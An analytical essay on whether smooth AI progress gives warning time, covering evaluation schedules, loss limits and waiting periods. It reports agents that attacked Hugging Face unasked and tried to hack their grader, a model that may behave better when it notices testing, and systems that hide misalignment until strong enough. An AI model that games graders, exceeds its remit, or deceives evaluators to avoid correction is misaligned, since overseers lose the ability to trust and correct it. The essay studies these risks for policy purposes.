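The timing of a jump also matters. In the 2020 post that separated the meanings of "discontinuity", Englander argues that a jump to AGI, or just before it, could give one group a decisive lead. He considers an earlier jump mostly irrelevant because others have time to catch up. Reasoning models so far fit the pattern of an earlier jump. OpenAI was the only company publicly known to have the method for about four months, until DeepSeek released R1.

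A lead can also become very large without any jump, as Barnett accepts. European countries used rifles to conquer much of the world, although rifles improved only gradually from decade to decade. In AI, a fixed lead in months could turn into a growing lead in ability. If two projects follow the same curve and one is m months behind, the leader's advantage is

2^(m/d)

where d is the doubling time in months. A six-month lead is worth a factor of 1.4 when capability doubles every twelve months. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every two months, the same six months are worth a factor of 8. Neither project's curve has a jump in it. The follower might close the gap by copying or stealing the leader's methods, but the smoothness of the curve does nothing to guarantee that.

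A smooth takeoff can also be short. One participant in an online debate imagined that the first AI able to transform the economy would take 3 × 10³³ operations to train, and a vastly superhuman one 10³⁴. Developers could then go from the first to the second just by scaling up training compute about threefold, perhaps within a year. Englander thinks a short, continuous takeoff might still let one group win, because a company or government can probably keep a secret for a few months.

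Continuity limits how far one project can get ahead in a single step, but the lead a project can build over a year depends at least as much on the speed of progress and on how easily others can copy its work.

### What rivals can see coming

Foreseeability affects takeoff earlier, by influencing how many projects compete. Christiano's explanation of smooth progress in large fields requires investors to notice a new technology while it still lags behind the old one, so on his view widespread foresight helps make progress continuous.

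But foresight narrows a lead only if rivals have the resources and the confidence to act on it. Scientists in Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union knew that a nuclear bomb might be possible, and all three countries did some work on one. Only the United States spent enough to have one by 1945, and the Soviet Union took another four years.

It can also make a takeoff faster. Investors who expect AI to become valuable pay for more chips and researchers, which brings the valuable systems closer. A similar effect complicates the idea that gradual progress leaves more time. Suppose AGI requires 20 years of research at the human pace. If AI is no help until the end, it arrives in year 20 without warning. Now suppose that AI doubles the pace of research from year 10 and quadruples it from year 13:

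10 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 20

AGI arrives in year 14 in the gradual case and year 20 in the sudden one, so people who start preparing immediately have 14 or 20 years. People who wait until they see useful AI have four years in the gradual case and none in the sudden one.

### Whether developers can fix faults as they appear

Barnett also cares about continuity because AI systems might behave well while they are weak, to avoid being modified, and turn on their developers once they are strong enough. Developers could try to ensure that no system ever deceives them, or they could catch deceptive systems as they arise and shut them down. The second approach is hopeless if a system can leap beyond all human control overnight. But if each system is only slightly better than its predecessors, some of which monitor it, Barnett expects a failure to look more like "a bad product rollout" than a takeover.

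This seems right for faults that developers can see early. It is less convincing for the fault Barnett starts from, a system that waits until it can win, because developers would see nothing to fix beforehand. A small gain in ability might change whether waiting makes sense for the system. Barnett partly anticipates this by recommending that, if a continuous takeoff is likely, researchers focus on problems that people can't solve as they come up.

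### The argument from smooth progress to warning time

Warning time is the time between a signal that decision-makers accept and the arrival of the danger it signals. The usual argument that a smooth takeoff provides plenty of warning time has four premises.

1. If progress is smooth, weaker systems with milder versions of the same dangers will come before the truly dangerous ones.
2. People will recognise these forerunners as a warning.
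3. Enough calendar time will remain between the warning and the danger.
4. The people who see the warning will be able to act on it.

Each premise could fail even if every capability metric stayed exactly on its trend.

### Whether weaker forerunners appear

At least one plausible forerunner has already occurred. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, although nobody had asked them to. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes agents that sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

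Forerunners may look much less dangerous than their successors, though. Suppose an attack succeeds only if an agent gets 50 independent steps right in a row. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about once in 200 attempts. At 98% per step, it will succeed more than a third of the time. The weaker agent is a forerunner on a smooth curve, but someone who watches it fail 20 times could reasonably conclude that it isn't dangerous.

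### Whether people recognise the warning

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* is the best-known argument that they won't. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who were with two actors who ignored it.

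Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. An alarm is useful mainly because everyone hears it, so nobody has to worry about looking foolish by leaving. He sees no equivalent for AGI. Each advance gives individuals some reason for concern, but none makes it socially safe for everyone to act at once.

The essay also argues that a technology can seem far off even to the people about to build it. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers achieved powered flight, Wilbur told Orville it was fifty years away. Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. The panelists had been willing to call AGI decades away, but after a silence they offered a couple of tentative answers to this question.

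These examples show that experts can fail to see that an advance is close, but not how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose them to make that point. They also don't settle whether a break in the trend would be easier to notice than smooth progress.

Englander answered that a jump might itself alert people to the danger, whereas they could get used to slow change. Continuous but very fast progress could also alert them, because they would see the world "start going crazy".

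ChatGPT alarmed people even though it wasn't much of a jump in capability. When OpenAI released it in November 2022, programmers had been able to use similar models for months, but it made AI a public issue almost at once. People probably respond more to what they can see and use than to where a system falls relative to the trend.

Amodei's change of mind supports Englander to some extent. Amodei says he now wants to slow down because AI began advancing "drastically faster" in about the summer of 2026 and because of the Hugging Face attack. The first reason is a change in the slope of a trend, and the second is an incident that anyone could read about. Both warned at least one person with the power to respond. But Amodei also notes that others could easily dismiss the attack, since it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. A mild early incident leaves people time to react but also makes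 it easier for them to justify doing nothing.

### Whether enough time remains

The time left over after a response, if any, is

S = n × d − w − r

where n is the number of doublings before the metric reaches a dangerous level, d is the doubling time, w is the wait until the next evaluation and r is the time a response takes.

Suppose a metric doubles every four months and the capability it measures will become dangerous after three more doublings, or 12 months. The next evaluation is six months away, and the response takes another nine months. Then S = 3 × 4 − 6 − 9 = −3, so the response comes three months too late even though the metric stayed on trend throughout.

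Suppose that a single new system will jump straight to the dangerous level. If people foresee the jump and start the same nine-month response 24 months ahead, they finish 15 months early. Small changes to the smooth case also matter.

| Case | Months to spare |
|---|---|
| Smooth trend, as above | −3 |
| The same, but the wait for the evaluation is three months | 0 |
| The same as the first case, but the metric doubles every three months | −6 |
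| The same as the first case, but the response takes five months | 1 |
| Jump that people foresee and act on 24 months ahead | 15 |

The comparison is a little unfair to smooth progress. An analyst could also have extended the smooth curve 24 months ahead, and people who acted then would have had the same 15 months to spare. The outcome in both cases depends on when people act. The analyst would probably have had an easier time convincing them, because the analyst could show them a graph, while someone who predicts a jump can offer only a theory.

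Early warning is also less useful if there is nothing relevant to study. For this reason, Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He compares safety research on the models of that time to studying human psychology with bacteria. People who foresee a jump 24 months ahead may have to prepare for a system unlike any they can test. If progress is smooth, they can spend the last 12 months testing systems that increasingly resemble the one they are preparing for.

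The least certain quantity is r. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. If Lifland is right, a 12-month warning is far too short, however frequent the evaluations are.

AI might shorten the response by doing some of the work. Englander expects that, if progress is continuous, systems just short of AGI could do a great deal of safety research in a short time. In the example, halving the response time to four and a half months would mean finishing six weeks before the danger arrives instead of three months after. But if the same AI also halved the doubling time, the danger would arrive on the day of the evaluation. There is also a limit to how much AI can speed up the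 parts of a response that involve passing laws or negotiating with other countries.

### Whether those who see the danger can act

In 1941, the British MAUD committee sent its report on the atomic bomb to Lyman Briggs, the official in charge of American uranium research. Nobody replied, so the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States that August to find out why. He discovered that Briggs had put the report in a safe without showing it to his own committee. The forecast had reached the right office, but the American government gained no warning time from it for several weeks.

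People who work in AI laboratories have the clearest view of AI progress today because they see models before the public does. 机器之心 compares Anthropic's released and unreleased models using the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Month in 2026 | Released model | Unreleased model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1, 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | Opus 5.5, 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
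| November | Fable 5.2, 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

The unreleased model from September scored higher than any model the public could use in November. Released models had gained 9.5 points in the five months up to November, so a gap of 6.9 points equals between three and four months of progress at that rate. Three pairs of scores are too few to establish that the gap is widening. If it is, public benchmark results are becoming a less accurate guide to how capable the best existing models are.

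OpenAI's loss figures show how this changes a forecast. OpenAI expects transformative capabilities to begin at a loss of about 0.70. Its best released model is at 0.761, and an unreleased one from November is at 0.732. At the rate that Cotra and colleagues measured after the kink, someone who knew only about the released model would expect OpenAI to reach 0.70 in nearly five months, while someone who also knew about the unreleased model would expect it in two and a half. If a response took four months, only the first person would think there was still time for it.

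Outside evaluators can narrow this difference, within limits. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid publishing details that might help competitors. Even with access to the private data, both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about how to interpret much of that evidence.

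The redactions point to a tradeoff in publishing a laboratory's internal results, which gives the public more warning but also shows rivals which methods are worth copying. When OpenAI published its loss curve, Pachocki wrote that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the concern about competitors.

Even the people who run the laboratories can do only part of what they think necessary. Amodei believes that some of the most useful coordination between companies is legally difficult without government support. By the end of November, four months after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic had brought in embedded evaluators with access much like an employee's. It had also announced a short trial of a waiting period and a delay to its next pretraining run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls such actions first steps and offers only an early outline of the legislation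 that might follow.

### Evaluation intervals and safety margins

The safety frameworks that AI companies have published since 2023 depend heavily on continuity. If a model passes a company's tests for dangerous abilities, the company assumes that models will stay safe until they have improved by a certain amount. Several frameworks measured that amount in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computation.

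| Framework | Test again when effective compute grows by | Test again also |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | Every 3 months |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | After a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | After 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4 times | After 6 months of fine-tuning progress |

Anthropic's 2023 policy also aimed for a safety margin of six times effective compute, chosen to be larger than the fourfold increase between tests. If a model passes at just under one sixth of the dangerous level, it will be at about two thirds of that level at the next test, which leaves time to stop. But if a new training method makes the fourfold increase as effective as a tenfold one, the model will be well past the dangerous level by the next test.

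A company should count a better method as extra effective compute and therefore test sooner. But if it estimates effective compute from pretraining loss, it will miss improvements like o1 and o3, which barely changed the loss. The time limits are meant to catch such cases, but o1-mini gained about a year's progress on the public record in twelve weeks, about half of a six-month interval.

Capabilities also change more within a fixed interval as progress speeds up. When METR's time horizon doubled every seven months, it grew by a factor of 1.8 in six months. At the recent doubling time of three and a half months, it grows by a factor of 3.3. Anthropic's February 2026 policy instead provides for risk reports every three to six months, which leaves the same problem.

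Laws that apply above a threshold of training computation rest on a stronger assumption, that larger pretraining runs lead to more advanced AI. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers in several countries were relying on this assumption just as companies were turning to reasoning while a model answers. The problem now extends to pretraining itself. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as 机器之心 reports. According to an Anthropic co-founder, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold ten times lower.

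Amodei proposes a trigger for risk assessments that depends less on the trend. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. A jump couldn't then fall between two scheduled tests, though companies assessing a model at the start of training would still have to predict what it will be able to do at the end.

### Limits on pretraining loss

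Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity (another form of pretraining loss) and other measurements. No developer would go below a given loss until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone.

The main advantage of tracking loss is that it could give earlier warning. A developer can measure loss before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to act, and so could stop before creating the dangerous version. Loss also reflects a wide range of abilities and takes longer to level off than most benchmark scores, so it may signal new abilities before anyone has designed a test for them.

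*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki admits: developers' figures are hard to compare, loss doesn't translate into tests that people can act on, loss leaves out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve the first problem fairly easily with a shared dataset.

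The difficulty of translating loss into abilities seems more serious for warning time. A limit on loss protects people only if a slightly lower loss brings a slightly more capable model. Nobody knows which loss value corresponds to the ability to do, say, original neuroscience research, so a limit at 0.72 might be far too strict or already too late. Larsen and colleagues aren't very worried about this, because they think AI progress should slow immediately anyway.

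### Anthropic's objections

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit.

The most straightforward problem is that loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 but allowed it to build the more capable o3, so the proposal would have missed the largest recent break in the capability trend. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that reinforcement learning could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even smarter AI under the same limit.

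A developer could also make its loss look worse than it should. Kaplan suggests that the developer could change how it adjusts the learning rate near the end of training, or train the model partly on something other than predicting the next token. This would cost the developer almost nothing, because customers don't buy a model for its loss. A developer that wanted a bad score on a capability index, by contrast, would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. Larsen and colleagues give the cruder example of a company that trains a model never to use the letter Z. The model might be extremely capable, but it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite. An auditor would easily spot this trick but might miss subtler ones.

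The most important objection for safety is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is the riskier stage. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a mistake in one environment's rewards can teach a model to chase scores in unwanted ways. Kaplan also reports misalignment scores (lower is better) for four models that went through similar later training.

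| Model, from weakest to strongest pretraining | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, but there are only four of them, all from one company, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better than it would have outside a test. If so, the table would be a case where forerunners have the fault people are looking for but don't show it in tests.

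OpenAI has reason to worry about the opposite risk. As loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives monitors less to read. Kaplan concedes this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Neither company has shown which effect is larger. Anthropic considers limits on pretraining the less attractive option, and both companies have a commercial interest in the answer.

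Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures, including capability scores taken after all training is complete, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica similarly argues that the share of development work done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. Together, these measures would have detected o3's jump in capability, but they would still miss abilities that no benchmark covers and would detect some dangers only after the model existed.

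### Jumps that a limit can store up

A limit can also cause a jump later. Larsen and colleagues point out that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force, and developers could use them all as soon as it was lifted. Someone might also steal the methods, or a company might break the agreement.

Suppose developers train models only to a fixed loss for a year, while their methods improve enough to have lowered it by 0.156. When the limit ends, the next model could make the whole year's progress in one step. This jump would be entirely foreseeable, and by AI Impacts' formula it would not be a discontinuity, because it would only return progress to the earlier trend. But monitors trained on last year's models would have to check one a year more advanced, without any of the intermediate versions that are supposed to make smooth progress safer.

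Larsen and colleagues still support the limit because the benefits of the delay may outweigh the harm from faster progress afterwards. They would prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well, which would make the jump smaller.

### Waiting periods and delays

Amodei's alternative is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation. Unlike an evaluation schedule, it guarantees a fixed amount of calendar time after a new model appears, whether the model is on the trend or far above it.

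Lifland and colleagues have estimated how much time such measures would gain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying out | About 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days |

These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low. The six-week delay made headlines, including *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), but it probably gains the least because other research continues in the meantime.

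In the earlier example, the response came three months too late. A two-month delay alone would not have been enough. Halving the wait for the evaluation would have gained more time, and doing both would have left two months to spare.

A waiting period also depends on someone deciding that a model is significantly more capable than the last one. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure, which would make that decision difficult. If a model improved mainly in something the company's tests didn't cover, the company could immediately use it to help develop the next model.
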